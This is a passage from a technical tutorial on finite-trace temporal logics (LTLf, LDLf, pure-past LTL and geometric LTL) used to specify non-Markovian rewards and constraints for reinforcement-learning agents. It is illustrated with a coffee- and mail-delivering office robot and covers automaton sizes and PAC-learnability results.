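For arbitrary formulas, φ U ψ becomes ⟨(φ?; true)∗⟩(ψ ∧ ¬end).

[true∗]dock is false on every trace, because true∗ also matches up to the extra position n + 1, where no proposition is true. The correct translation of G dock is [true∗](dock ∨ end). The original 2013 definition has no extra position. There, a regular expression ρ becomes ⟨ρ⟩Last, with Last true at the final step, so ⟨(true; true)∗⟩Last is true on traces of odd length instead of even length. With the later definition, ⟨(true; true)∗⟩end is true on traces of even length.

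### Repeating a procedure

Suppose the robot's instructions are: "Collect letters in the mail room and take them to the front desk, as often as necessary, then return to the dock. Repeat until the shift ends." If each move takes one step, the LDLf formula follows the instructions almost word for word:

⟨((mail; desk)∗; dock)∗⟩end

We can evaluate it on the trace {mail}, {desk}, {mail, desk}, {mail, desk}, {dock}, where the robot makes its second delivery at the hatch.

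1. mail; desk matches from 0 to 2, and again from 2 to 4. The second match counts step 2 as the mail room and step 3 as the desk.
2. (mail; desk)∗ therefore matches from 0 to 0, 2 and 4.
3. dock matches only from 4 to 5, so (mail; desk)∗; dock matches from 0 to 5.
4. One round of the outer repetition leads to position 5, where end is true. The formula is true.

If the robot spends only one step at the hatch, the formula is false, because the second delivery has no separate step for the desk.

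Brafman and colleagues use the same pattern for a physician who should check a patient and update the record, repeatedly, and then upload the records. They also give an LTLf version for events that exclude each other. For the robot it is:

(¬desk W mail) ∧ G(desk → X(¬desk W mail)) ∧ G(mail → X desk) ∧ G(desk → X(dock ∨ mail))

They list a fifth condition, which is always true and can be dropped. The two versions agree if exactly one of the three propositions is true at each step. If all three can be false at a step, the LTLf version accepts the trace { }, which the LDLf version rejects.

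Path expressions can also describe programs with branches and loops:

if b then ρ₁ else ρ₂ = (b?; ρ₁) + (¬b?; ρ₂)

while b do ρ = (b?; ρ)∗; ¬b?

In one LDLf example, while it is hot, the agent must turn on the air conditioning if it is off and must not turn it off if it is on. Once it is no longer hot, the agent may take any action for one step. The formula requires these two instructions to repeat until the end of the trace. Each round ends with the free step, so an episode that ends on a hot step violates the formula, even if the agent followed the air-conditioning instruction at every hot step.

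### All regular properties at the same cost

Every regular expression ρ can be written as the LDLf formula ⟨ρ⟩end, and every LDLf formula has an equivalent regular expression. LDLf can therefore express exactly the properties that finite automata can check. By a result from around 1960, these are also the properties of finite traces that monadic second-order logic (MSO) can express. MSO extends first-order logic with variables that stand for sets of steps. For example, a trace has even length if some set of steps contains the first step and exactly one of every two neighbouring steps, but not the last step.

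The extra power doesn't make satisfiability harder in the worst case. It is PSPACE-complete, as for LTLf. The proof translates a formula into an automaton by unfolding path expressions one step at a time:

- ⟨ρ₁; ρ₂⟩φ becomes ⟨ρ₁⟩⟨ρ₂⟩φ.
- ⟨ρ₁ + ρ₂⟩φ becomes ⟨ρ₁⟩φ ∨ ⟨ρ₂⟩φ.
- ⟨ρ∗⟩φ becomes φ ∨ ⟨ρ⟩⟨ρ∗⟩φ.

The formula E = ⟨(true; true)∗⟩end expresses that a trace has even length. It unfolds to end ∨ ⟨true⟩⟨true⟩E. After one step the remaining requirement is ⟨true⟩E, and after another it is E again. If the trace ends when E remains, the formula holds because end is true. If it ends when ⟨true⟩E remains, the formula fails because a step is missing. These two requirements are the two states of the DFA.

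The number of requirements that can arise is linear in the length of the formula. As in the construction for LTLf, there can be exponentially many sets of requirements, but a search for a satisfying trace can store one set at a time, which takes polynomial memory. LTLf formulas translate into LDLf in linear time, so LDLf satisfiability is at least as hard as LTLf satisfiability. The DFA can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as for LTLf.

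The unfolding needs a safeguard because a loop such as (dry? + dock)∗ can go round without reading a step, which leads its unfolding back to itself. The 2013 construction excluded only loops made entirely of tests. *Computational methods for Dynamic Answer Set Programming* (2025) notes that the translation led to circular definitions for some formulas, and that a later one into two-way automata resolved the problem. The 2018 algorithm avoids this circularity by discarding any round that returns to the start of the loop before reading a step.

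### Why not use regular expressions directly?

De Giacomo and Vardi consider regular expressions too low-level for writing specifications, partly because they cannot directly express "not" and "and". In LDLf, a designer can add "stay dry" to the delivery rounds by appending ∧ ⟨(¬wet)∗⟩end. In a plain regular expression, the condition must be repeated in every part, as in ((mail ∧ ¬wet; desk ∧ ¬wet)∗; dock ∧ ¬wet)∗. This is still manageable, but merging two expressions that both contain loops is much harder.

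Their own paper shows how easy it is to get a regular expression wrong. Its printed expression for the response pattern, with the robot's propositions substituted, is true∗; (¬request + true∗; coffee). This requires only that the last step has coffee or no request, so it accepts the trace {request}, { }, where the coffee never comes. A correct expression is (¬request)∗ + true∗; coffee; (¬request)∗. The LTLf formula G(request → F coffee) is easier to get right.

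If regular expressions themselves allowed "not" and "and", checking whether any trace matches an expression would be nonelementary, meaning that no fixed-height tower of exponentials bounds the running time. LDLf avoids this because it negates only formulas, which describe the whole rest of the trace from some position rather than a stretch in the middle. Negating a formula only swaps ⟨ρ⟩ with [ρ] and "or" with "and", which adds no states to the automaton that the construction starts from.

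### Rewards in LDLf

Brafman and colleagues chose LDLf for the formulas in their formula–reward pairs. LDLf formulas also translate into DFAs, so the product MDP needs no changes.

A reward for every second cup of coffee needs the extra power:

⟨((¬coffee)∗; coffee; (¬coffee)∗; coffee)∗⟩end

If a robot is rewarded for every second cup it delivers, and it delivers cups at steps 4, 7 and 9, it earns the reward only at step 7. No LTLf formula can express this rule, because on traces where the robot delivers a cup at every step, the formula would have to be true exactly when the trace length is even, which LTLf cannot express.

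Their own examples make a weaker case. The 2017 version of the paper lists twelve reward patterns from earlier work, such as rewarding only the first cup after a request, and gives an LTLf formula for each. Another example is that a robot must get a new permission before each entry to a restricted area. The 2017 version considers it very unlikely that an LTLf formula for this exists. But if permission never arrives at the same step as an entry, this formula works:

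(¬enter W permit) ∧ G(enter → N(¬enter W permit))

This is the "alternate precedence" pattern from business processes, written with the weak next. If permission and entry can happen in the same step, the LDLf formula wrongly accepts {permit, enter}, {enter}, where the robot enters twice with one permission, because it can match the first step as the permission and ignore the entry.

### Restraining bolts

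In *Star Wars*, a restraining bolt is a device that limits what a droid can do. De Giacomo and colleagues gave this name to the separate device in the party example from the previous section, which tracks a formula about the guests' ages that the robot itself cannot evaluate. The setup has two parts:

- The agent has its own states S, actions A and reward R. It doesn't know the transition probabilities.
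- The bolt has its own set of atomic propositions, separate from the agent's features, and pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ) of formulas over these propositions and rewards.

Both the agent's state s and the bolt's propositions are functions of the same underlying world. The agent sees its own state and the memory states q₁, …, qₘ of the formulas' DFAs. When the agent takes action a in state s and reaches s′, it receives

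R(s, a, s′) + the sum of rᵢ over every i whose DFA is now in an accepting state

Under the main theorem, the agent can learn an optimal policy by treating (q₁, …, qₘ, s) as the state of an ordinary MDP. The agent does not see the bolt's propositions, and nobody has to model how they relate to the agent's features.

The paper's proof relies on the unjustified claim that the bolt's current propositions don't help predict the next ones once we know the memory states, the agent's state and the action. This can be false. Suppose a guest is a minor in half of all episodes, and the formula is G ¬(alcohol ∧ minor). The memory state is "no violation yet" whatever the guest's age. If the robot serves the guest a beer and the memory state doesn't change, the guest must be an adult, so a second beer is safe. But the memory state and the robot's own state might not record the first beer, so together they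 may not be enough to choose the best action. The theorem holds if the agent's state and the memory states together contain everything that helps predict the bolt's propositions. In the party experiment, people sat at fixed places, so the robot could infer from its location whom it was serving.

The experiments used small simulated environments and Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent also received extra rewards for progress through the DFA.

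| Environment | What the bolt required | Agent | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks | clear the columns from left to right | moves and fires | 5 minutes |
| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks | the same | only moves | 1 hour |
| Sapientino, a children's grid game | visit two cells of each colour, in a fixed order of colours | moves in any direction | 3 minutes |
| Sapientino | visit all three cells of each colour, in a fixed order of colours | drives and turns | 1 hour |
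| Cocktail party, two guests | one drink and one snack each, and no alcohol for minors | moves, grasps and delivers | 3 minutes |

The agents learned policies that met the requirements in all five cases. But the time limits were chosen for each problem so that this would always happen, and the paper doesn't compare the method with any other. The results show that an agent can learn to follow a rule about features it doesn't observe, and that the same bolt can work with different agents, but they don't show how well this scales.

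A restraining bolt only adds rewards, so an agent may still break a rule if its own reward for doing so is larger. De Giacomo and colleagues state that they don't guarantee compliance during or after training, since a designer can write a formula that the agent cannot satisfy.

### Is the extra power used?

LTLf can express all of the bolt's requirements in the table, which concern order, counting up to a fixed number and avoidance, so none of them needs LDLf. The only task formula the paper prints, for Sapientino, is an LTLf formula.

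Periodic tasks that need LDLf, such as maintenance after every tenth delivery, are easy to invent, but clear examples are hard to find in recent reinforcement learning papers. *Do It for HER*, *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* and a paper by Adalat and Belardinelli, all from 2025 or 2026, start from LTLf or a variant of it. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) mentions LDLf alongside LTLf as a logic for episodic tasks, but only when discussing related work.

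A designer who does have such a task could also write the DFA by hand. Learning requires only the DFA, and the restraining bolt works equally well with one that didn't come from a formula. For the reward on every second cup, a DFA with three states is arguably easier to check than the formula:

| Memory state | Pays? | After a step with coffee | After a step without coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| pair just completed (start) | yes | one cup of a pair | waiting for a new pair |
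| one cup of a pair | no | pair just completed | one cup of a pair |
| waiting for a new pair | no | one cup of a pair | waiting for a new pair |

Formulas are better than hand-written DFAs for combining requirements. In the earlier example where ten people can each request coffee, the DFA has 1,024 states. Also requiring an even number of steps doubles this to 2,048 but adds only one short condition to the formula. De Giacomo and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to design the memory by hand except in very simple cases. A designer can also use both methods, since the product MDP can combine a hand-written DFA with ones translated from formulas. Tools such as Lydia, which Favorito lists among the software for finite traces, translate both LTLf and LDLf into DFAs.

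## Why write the formula about the past?

To reward the office robot for every cup of coffee, a designer who uses LTLf has to write F(coffee ∧ last). This is because an LTLf formula describes the trace from its first step, but the reward depends on the step that has just happened. A formula in pure-past LTL (PPLTL) is evaluated at the last step and can refer only to that step and earlier ones, so the same condition is just coffee. This suits rewards, which can also depend only on what has already happened.

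### The past operators

PPLTL replaces X and U with two operators that look backwards, Y ("yesterday") and S ("since"). O ("once") and H ("historically") are abbreviations:

- Y φ is true at step i if i > 0 and φ is true at step i − 1.
- φ S ψ is true at step i if there is some k ≤ i such that ψ is true at step k and φ is true at every step after k, up to and including i.
- O φ = ⊤ S φ is true if φ is true now or was true earlier.
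- H φ = ¬O¬φ is true if φ has been true at every step so far.

A finite trace satisfies a PPLTL formula if the formula is true at the trace's last step. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2020), give the example done ∧ (clean S decontaminated), which is true when a robot has finished its task and has stayed in clean areas since its decontamination.

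Y requires a previous step, so Y wet and Y ¬wet are both false at step 0. X causes the same problem at the last step of a finite trace. The LTLf formula G(wet → X ¬wet) accidentally forbids ending on a wet step, and the PPLTL formula H(wet → Y ¬wet) accidentally forbids starting on one. Rewriting the PPLTL formula as H(wet → ¬Y wet) fixes it. The problem is usually easier to handle at the start of a trace, because designers tend to know how an episode starts and often don't know how it will end.

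### One stored bit

The value of a since formula follows from the current step and its own previous value:

φ S ψ is true now exactly when ψ is true now, or φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago.

The corresponding rule for U refers to the next step, so we had to fill in the until column in the first section from the bottom up. With S, we can fill in its column from the top down during the run.

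Suppose the robot should earn a reward only for the first cup after a request. The formula is coffee ∧ Y(¬coffee S request). On the trace {request}, { }, {coffee}, {coffee}, its values are:

| Step | True propositions | Stored bit: was ¬coffee S request true one step ago? | ¬coffee S request | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request | no | true | false |
| 1 | none | yes | true | false |
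| 2 | coffee | yes | false | true |
| 3 | coffee | no | false | false |

The robot needs one bit of memory. At step 2 the bit is on and there is coffee, so the robot earns the reward. That coffee makes ¬coffee S request false, so the bit is off at step 3 and the robot earns nothing for the second cup.

The Y is necessary. Without it, ¬coffee S request would have to hold at a step where coffee is true, which is possible only if the request comes at that same step. With it, a cup delivered at the same step as the request earns no reward, and the request stays open for the next cup. If the labelling function allows both events at the same step, the designer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

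Longer formulas work in the same way, with one bit for each Y, S, O or H. Aminof and colleagues describe the result as a symbolic DFA, which an algorithm can produce from the formula in linear time. It lists the bits and their update rules instead of tabulating every memory state. A formula with 40 temporal operators needs 40 bits, while the table could have about 2⁴⁰ rows. This makes the automaton easier to build, but an agent that learns a separate value for every memory state still has to visit each one that can occur.

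### Rewards for past behaviour

Bacchus and colleagues used this logic in 1996 to specify non-Markovian rewards, under the rule that gives the reward at every prefix satisfying the formula. The table adapts some of their formulas to the robot and gives the LTLf formula for the same condition. Steps 0 to 5 of the trace are {request}, { }, {coffee}, {coffee}, {request}, {coffee}.

| Reward for | PPLTL | LTLf | Steps at which the robot earns it |
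|---|---|---|---|
| every cup | coffee | F(coffee ∧ last) | 2, 3, 5 |
| the first cup ever | coffee ∧ ¬YO coffee | ¬coffee U (coffee ∧ last) | 2 |
| every step from the first cup on | O coffee | F coffee | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| every cup after a request | coffee ∧ O request | F(request ∧ F(coffee ∧ last)) | 2, 3, 5 |
| the first cup after each request | coffee ∧ Y(¬coffee S request) | F(request ∧ X(¬coffee U (coffee ∧ last))) | 2, 5 |
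| a cup one step after a request | coffee ∧ Y request | F(request ∧ X(coffee ∧ last)) | 5 |

Several formulas together can reward speed. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for a cup one step after a request, another 1 for a cup within two steps, and another 1 for a cup within three. A cup then earns 3, 2 or 1 in total for a delay of one, two or three steps. On the trace above, the robot earns 2 at step 2 and 3 at step 5, but it also earns 1 at step 3 for a request it has already served. Adding ∧ Y(¬coffee S request) to each formula removes this extra reward.

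To turn such a problem into an ordinary MDP, Bacchus and colleagues compute the regression of a formula through a step, which is what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now. The regression of coffee ∧ Y(¬coffee S request) through a step with coffee is ¬coffee S request. Through a step without coffee it is "false", because no history can make the formula true. Their algorithm applies regression backwards through the MDP to find which facts about the past can still affect a reward in each state, and stores only those. For instance, the robot doesn't need to remember whether anyone is waiting when it is at the bottom of a stairwell with no exit. In the worst case, this preparation takes exponentially many passes over the states. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) uses a translation that takes less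 computation. It adds one yes-or-no variable per temporal subformula and relies on the solver to ignore variables that make no difference.

### A future-time alternative

Neither of these papers reported an implementation. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, implemented both approaches and compared them with a logic of their own that looks forward. It adds to the future operators a symbol $, meaning "the agent receives the reward now". The reward for the first cup after each request becomes

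G(request → X(¬coffee W (coffee ∧ $)))

The software keeps track of what the formula still requires of the future. After the request at step 0, this includes ¬coffee W (coffee ∧ $), and nothing changes at step 1. When coffee arrives at step 2, the requirement would become false without a reward, so the software gives one and the requirement disappears. Nothing requires a reward at step 3. The robot gets the same reward at the same step as with the past formula.

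The forward-looking logic allows formulas that can't be used to reward an agent. For example, X coffee → $ requires a reward now if there will be coffee at the next step, which may not be known yet. Thiébaux and colleagues leave it to the designer to avoid such formulas, and their software raises an error when it detects that a reward was due earlier. A past formula avoids this problem because its truth depends only on what has already happened.

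Their experiments used artificial environments with up to 12 propositions, randomly generated environments, and an elevator problem. The type of reward affected the running time much more than the dynamics of the environment did. Rewarding the first time that n propositions are all true enlarges the MDP by a constant factor, while rewarding the agent when they were all true n steps ago enlarges it by a factor that grows like 2ⁿ, because the agent has to remember whether they were all true at each of the last n steps.

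The 1997 method was nearly always the fastest until it ran out of memory. All the past-time methods did badly on long sequences of events. Suppose a reward requires ten particular propositions to be true at ten consecutive steps from the start. It is enough to remember how much of the sequence has gone right so far, but a past formula written as a conjunction of separate conditions ("p₁ ten steps ago, p₂ nine steps ago" and so on) leads to more than 50 bits. The future-time method tracks only the rest of the sequence and was the fastest here. Part of the problem is how the past formula is written, since a nested version, such as p₃ ∧ Y(p₂ ∧ Y(p₁ ∧ ¬Y⊤)) for a sequence of three, needs only one bit per event. Thiébaux and colleagues found a similar effect with Yⁿ(p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ) and Yⁿp₁ ∧ … ∧ Yⁿpₙ, which mean the same. The second has n times as many temporal subformulas and took longer to solve.

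For rewards of the form "coffee now and a request k steps ago", the past-time methods did well when coffee was impossible, because the past formula is then false whatever the history. The future-time method did well when requests never came, because the future formula then never creates a requirement. In the elevator problem, the future-time method was the fastest on the larger instances. The past-time translations distinguished states by which passenger had just got out, which no longer matters for later rewards. But in the harder variant, where some passengers were entitled to priority services, the methods could handle only very small instances compared with the best classical planners, which work with goals instead of rewards. At a competition in 2000, one of those planners found optimal solutions for 20 passengers and 40 floors.

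These results are for planners that know the transition probabilities, and the hardware and solvers are twenty years old. How a formula is written also matters for a learning agent that keeps one bit per operator, because a badly written formula gives it more bits to learn from.

### Why the automaton is smaller

In 2020, De Giacomo and colleagues reviewed PPLTL as a specification language in its own right. Until then, past operators had mostly served as a technical device in proofs about LTL and LTLf. PPLTL can express exactly the same properties as LTLf, those definable in first-order logic over finite traces. But a PPLTL formula of length m has a DFA with at most about 2^m states, while the smallest DFA for an LTLf formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length.

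The first bound follows from the update rules, because a memory state only has to record which subformulas are true at the current step, and there are at most 2^m such combinations. An LTLf formula can be evaluated just as efficiently by working backwards from the last step, as in the until column of the first section, but an agent encounters the steps from first to last.

An example shows what that costs. Suppose that people order drinks by answering five yes-or-no questions (milk, sugar and so on), one at each step after the request. At the end of the shift a manager carries out a single check by giving five answers in the same way. The robot's goal is that somebody has ordered exactly that drink. A short LTLf formula expresses this, where Xⁱ stands for i X's in a row:

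F(request ∧ (Xⁱ yes ↔ F(check ∧ Xⁱ yes)) for every i from 1 to 5)

A DFA that reads the trace forwards reads the manager's answers last, so it has to record which of the 32 possible drinks people have ordered. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible sets. A DFA that reads the same trace backwards reads the manager's five answers first, so it needs to store only those and the last five it has read, which gives roughly a thousand combinations.

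De Giacomo and colleagues turn this into a proof for all formulas. They swap each past operator for its future counterpart, Y for X and S for U. The original formula is true on a trace exactly when the swapped one is true on the reversed trace. So a DFA that reads the swapped formula's traces backwards is a DFA that reads the original formula's traces forwards, and by a theorem from 1981 it needs only singly exponentially many states. (The swap usually changes the meaning. "The robot is in the room and got its permit earlier" becomes "the robot is in the room and will get its permit later".)

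The saving carries over to some decision problems. When actions have uncertain outcomes that the agent can observe, the worst-case time for planning is doubly exponential in the length of an LTLf goal but singly exponential in the length of a PPLTL goal. The worst-case time for solving MDPs with non-Markovian rewards improves in the same way. When actions are deterministic, the worst case is the same for both logics, because the planner can work with a nondeterministic automaton. PPLTL can still be more convenient in that case, because a PPLTL goal can be encoded into an ordinary planning problem. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic (Extended Abstract)* (Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) gives an encoding that adds no actions and at most linearly many Boolean variables.

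Extending PPLTL with regular expressions that are read backwards gives a past-time counterpart of LDLf. This logic can express the same properties as LDLf, such as that a trace has an even number of steps, and its DFAs, like those of PPLTL, are at most singly exponential in the size of the formula.

### The cost of switching

The smallest DFA for a property does not depend on the logic used to write it. G(request → F coffee) has a two-state DFA in either logic, and no past formula can reduce the 4.3 billion states in the drinks example. Each temporal operator in a PPLTL formula adds one bit of memory, which at most doubles the number of states, so a formula for that task needs about 32 operators, and with ten questions it would need about a thousand.

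A PPLTL formula has a DFA at most exponential in its length, so if an LTLf formula's smallest DFA is doubly exponential, any equivalent PPLTL formula must be exponentially long. Reversing all the traces shows that some short PPLTL formulas likewise have only long LTLf equivalents. Aminof and colleagues confirm that both translations are at least exponential in the worst case. The best method known in 2020 could produce a formula that is triply exponentially longer, and De Giacomo and colleagues left open whether anything better is possible. Translating an LTLf formula into PPLTL therefore doesn't give a designer a smaller automaton. The advantage is for tasks that have a short past formula to begin with.

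### Which tasks read naturally backwards

Thiébaux and colleagues illustrate the choice with children. Letting them have a strawberry dessert because they have been good all day fits the past, while promising a film if they tidy their room fits the future. The table gives both forms for several of the robot's tasks. (The two forms in the second row agree if a request and a cup never come at the same step.)

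| Task | LTLf | PPLTL |
|---|---|---|
| be at the desk now, having been in the mail room | F(mail ∧ F(desk ∧ last)) | desk ∧ O mail |
| a fresh request before every cup | (¬coffee W request) ∧ G(coffee → N(¬coffee W request)) | H(coffee → Y(¬coffee S request)) |
| stay dry until the coffee arrives | ¬wet U coffee | O(coffee ∧ ¬YO wet) |
| coffee after every request | G(request → F coffee) | ¬(¬coffee S (request ∧ ¬coffee)) |
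| mail room, then desk, then dock | F(mail ∧ XF(desk ∧ XF dock)) | O(dock ∧ YO(desk ∧ YO mail)) |

The first two rows are easier to read as formulas about the past, because the condition concerns how the robot got to where it is. In the second row, LTLf needs one part for the first cup and another for all the later ones. De Giacomo and colleagues give the same pair of formulas for buying a new ticket before each bus ride. Their past version is correct, but their LTLf version contains two errors. A missing negation makes it require a bus ride at the first step, and a strong next forbids ending the trace on a ride.

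The last two rows are easier to read as formulas about the future. The past version of the response formula means that nobody is waiting, which most people would need a moment to see. The past version of a list of instructions has them in reverse order, with the final destination first. A goal that never ends, such as GF dock, has no PPLTL version because there is no last step at which to evaluate it. PPLTL+ handles such goals by quantifying over prefixes.

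Permissions are perhaps the most natural use of the past operators. Suppose the robot needs a new permit for each entry to a restricted area. It may enter at the next step exactly when ¬enter S permit is true now, and before it acts, it knows whether the formula is true. The designer can therefore use action masking, which removes the action "enter" from the robot's choices whenever the formula is false. Masking prevents the violation if the robot can enter only by choosing that action, whereas a restraining bolt only changes the rewards.

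Thiébaux and colleagues' planner similarly ruled out any action that would break a hand-written rule, although its rules were formulas about the future. In a 2004 planning competition, it reached the goal in every run on six problems about stacking blocks and delivering boxes. Without the rules, it could not attempt any of the six.

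## What happens when temporal operators expire at random?

The formula G good requires an agent to stay in a good state forever. Suppose the office robot stands on a ramp and can hold its place with either of two brakes. At each step, the brake in use slips with probability ε, and if it slips, the robot rolls off the ramp for good. If ε is 0, the robot satisfies G good with probability 1. If ε is positive, the robot holds its place for n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the satisfaction probability is 0. By this measure, a brake that slips with probability one in a million at each step is as bad as one that slips with probability one half.

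Littman and colleagues used an example of this form to argue that an agent cannot reliably learn to satisfy plain LTL. If the robot tests each brake 10,000 times and neither slips, it still doesn't know which one is perfect, because a brake with ε = 0.000001 passes such a test with probability 0.99. A longer test doesn't help, since ε could be smaller still.

Discounted rewards don't have this weakness. By the Simulation Lemma (Kearns and Singh, 1998), a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is nearly optimal in the environment itself. Under the objective G good, however, even a tiny model error can lead to choosing the wrong brake.

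### Which LTL formulas an agent can learn

Yang and colleagues proved that only finitary formulas are PAC-learnable, which extends this problem to all other LTL formulas. In their definition of PAC-learnability, the designer chooses a margin and a failure probability δ. After sampling the environment, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose satisfaction probability is within the margin of the best possible. The number of samples must be at most polynomial in 1/margin, 1/δ, and the numbers of states and actions. This bound cannot depend on the transition probabilities because the agent doesn't know them.

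The proof starts with the formula F goal and two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g with two actions, a₁ and a₂. In the first environment, a₁ leads to the goal with probability p, and a₂ leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The second environment swaps the effects of the two actions.

1. In either environment, the right action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1.
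2. The satisfaction probabilities of any one policy in the two environments add up to 1, because the action that reaches the goal in one leads to the dead end in the other. If the margin is below ½, no policy is good enough in both.
3. Until the agent has seen an exit from g, the two environments look the same. Whatever policy the algorithm outputs at that point, it fails in at least one of them with probability ½ or more.
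4. With N samples, the agent sees no exit with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ. Half of this number must therefore be at most δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 16 samples if p = 0.1, 161 if p = 0.01, and 1,609 if p = 0.001. The bound grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no number of samples is enough for every environment.

The same construction works for any formula that is not finitary, because such a formula has an infinite trace with no finite prefix that determines whether the formula holds. For example, a robot that stays at its dock forever satisfies GF dock, but at any point it could still leave for good and violate the formula. If dock is true in g and in the goal state and false in the dead end, then satisfying GF dock in these environments is the same problem as satisfying F goal. For a finitary formula, the first H steps determine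 whether the formula holds, so the agent can use the product MDP and an existing algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

Alur and colleagues independently proved in 2021 that some LTL formulas have no PAC algorithm. They proved this for one safety formula, whereas Yang and colleagues proved it for every formula outside the finitary class.

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing methods, which paired each of five ways of turning a formula into rewards with each of three learning algorithms. One test used the formula F goal in the environment above, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. Every method eventually learned a policy within 0.1 of the optimum, but needed more samples as p decreased. A user who doesn't know p therefore can't tell when to stop training.

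### Assumptions that make LTL learnable

Certain knowledge about the environment removes the difficulty. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, the robot needs to test each brake only 459 times, because a brake that can slip would pass all of them with probability below 1 per cent. Yang and colleagues list earlier algorithms that rely on knowing such a minimum, or on knowing how long the environment takes to reach a steady state. They also mention one that works within a time budget and reports a guarantee on how good its policy is, though the guarantee can be trivial.

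*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) covers all of LTL with a bound that is polynomial in the usual quantities and the recurrence time, which is roughly how long a finite run must be to show, with high probability, the behaviour that an infinite run would repeat forever. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) gives a similar bound for reaching a goal against an opponent, assuming a limit on how long successful runs take to get there. This bound contains the tenth power of 1/margin, so halving the margin multiplies it by about a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) aims instead for a policy that becomes optimal in the limit.

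Some dependence on the transition probabilities is unavoidable. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) proves that for goals such as GF dock, an algorithm can need on the order of 1/p samples of each state and action, where p is a transition probability, even if it can choose any state and action to sample.

### Operators with a random time window

Littman and colleagues changed the logic instead. In geometric LTL (GLTL), each F, G or U expires at each step with a fixed probability θ, so its time window lasts 1/θ steps on average. For a single operator applied to propositions, the rules are:

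- F_θ a is true if a is true at some step no later than the one at which the operator expires.
- G_θ a is true if a is true at every step up to and including the one at which the operator expires.
- a U_θ b is true if b is true at some step no later than the expiry, and a is true at every step before that.

(The 2017 paper writes μ for the parameter and uses it in two opposite senses. In the introduction of the logic, μ is the probability that an operator continues, and in the tables that define the construction it is the probability that the operator expires. A later paper uses θ, which always means the probability of expiring.)

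Since the expiry is random, a formula has a probability of being true even on a fixed trace. If the robot first delivers coffee at step n, F_θ coffee is true with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. If the floor is first wet at step n, G_θ ¬wet is true with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. The agent's objective is to maximize the probability that the formula is true, over both the environment's randomness and the expiries.

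We can now calculate the value V of G_θ good for a brake that slips with probability ε. The robot starts in the good state. With probability θ the operator expires at once, and the formula is true. Otherwise the robot must get through another step, which it does with probability 1 − ε, and then its situation is the same as before:

V = θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)V

Solving for V gives

V = θ / (θ + (1 − θ)ε)

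| Slip probability ε | G good (LTL) | G_θ good, θ = 0.1 | G_θ good, θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.910 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.917 | 0.503 |

The value now changes gradually with ε. Its slope is steepest at ε = 0, where it is (1 − θ)/θ, so with θ = 0.1 an error of 0.001 in the estimate of ε changes the value by at most 0.009. A brake with ε of 0.001 or more passes 3,000 tests with a probability of only 5 per cent, and any brake with a smaller ε is worth at least 0.991. The robot can therefore choose a brake after 3,000 clean tests without having to find out whether it is perfect. (The 2017 paper gives the value as θ/(θ + ε), which lacks the factor 1 − θ. For ε = 0.01 and θ = 0.1 this gives 0.909 instead of 0.917.)

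The value of F_θ coffee equals a discounted return with a reward of 1 for the first delivery and γ = 1 − θ, so GLTL also favours early success. Unlike a plain reward, GLTL can express avoidance correctly. In the penalty example, ¬bad U_θ goal has value 0 for a₁ and (1 − p)(1 − θ)² for a₂, so a₂ is better for every p below 1.

### From a formula to a small random machine

Littman and colleagues translate each formula into a "specification MDP", a small machine with a starting state, an accepting state and a rejecting state. It resembles a DFA, except that some of its moves are random. The machine for a proposition reads one step and then accepts or rejects. Negation swaps accepting and rejecting. For "and", two machines run side by side, and the combination rejects as soon as either does. The machine for F_θ φ or G_θ φ runs the machine for φ inside it and checks it after every step:

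| Machine for φ | Machine for F_θ φ | Machine for G_θ φ |
|---|---|---|
| has accepted | accepts | accepts with probability θ, otherwise restarts the machine for φ |
| has rejected | rejects with probability θ, otherwise restarts the machine for φ | rejects |
| is still running | rejects with probability θ, otherwise continues | accepts with probability θ, otherwise continues |

The final step combines the machine with the environment, as in a product MDP. A run ends when the machine accepts or rejects, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the machine accepts. Maximizing this reward is the same as maximizing the probability that the formula is true.

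The geometric distribution keeps the machine small. An operator that has lasted 50 steps is no more likely to expire at the next step than one that has just started, so the machine doesn't need to count steps. A fixed deadline of 100 steps would need about 100 memory states.

Littman and colleagues demonstrate the method on two grids of 25 cells with the formula

(¬blue U_θ red) ∧ F_θ(red ∧ F_θ green)

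The agent must reach a red cell without touching a blue one, then go to a green cell. It occasionally moves in the wrong direction, so the best policy keeps some distance from cells that could cause failure. In the second grid, blue cells form a partial wall between red and green. The agent goes around the wall to reach red, then walks straight through it to green, because the ban on blue ends once it reaches red. An ordinary reward would have to make both red and green attractive, and the agent might stop at either. The combined MDP has 98 states. The policies are optimal for a known environment, so the example shows that the translation produces the intended behaviour. It doesn't show how many samples a learning agent would need.

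### What does a nested formula mean?

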